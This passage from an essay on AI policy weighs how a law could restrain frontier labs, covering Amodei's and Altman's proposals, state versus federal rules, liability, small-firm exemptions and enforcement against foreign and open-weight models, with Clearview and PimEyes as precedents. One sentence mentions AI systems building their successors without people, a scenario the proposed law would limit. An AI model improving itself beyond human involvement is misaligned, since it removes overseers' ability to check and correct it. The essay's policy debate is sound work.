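A law could restrain every lab at once without requiring them to trust one another or raising antitrust problems. Both Altman and Amodei now ask for one in some form. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Amodei's November essay proposes that US legislation require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators in each lab. The legislation would also govern the pace of the most advanced development, including a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their successors without people.

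Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees. They also agree that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued.

The history of the Illinois biometric law supports leaving state laws in force. The Illinois law restrained Clearview nationwide while Congress passed nothing. If a federal AI law had overridden it, nothing would have taken its place.

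Amodei proposes making AI companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This is weaker than the Illinois law. Someone suing over a cyberattack would have to prove that the lab had been careless and that its model had contributed to the damage, whereas Illinois residents only had to show that they had not consented, and the law set a minimum payment. An AI law that set a fixed penalty for releasing a model without the required tests would be much easier to enforce than a general duty of care.

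Companies that ask for regulation tend to ask for rules they can accept, as Microsoft did with facial recognition. Established AI labs could easily afford audits that a smaller competitor could not. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its policy and recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But an exemption for small firms would have covered Clearview in 2019, so a law should base any exemption on the model's capabilities rather than the company's size.

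The hardest problem is enforcing rules against companies abroad. German officials gave up on PimEyes after it ignored their letters, and an American law would not directly bind a Beijing company that posts its weights online. Amodei proposes continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. He welcomes the White House's agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of a shared limit on releases.

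Regulators can sometimes act against a supplier's customers instead, as Sweden did when it fined its own police for using Clearview. Governments could set conditions for the cloud companies that run open-weight models and for the businesses that build products on them. Those conditions would not cover anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, including the attackers who worry people most.
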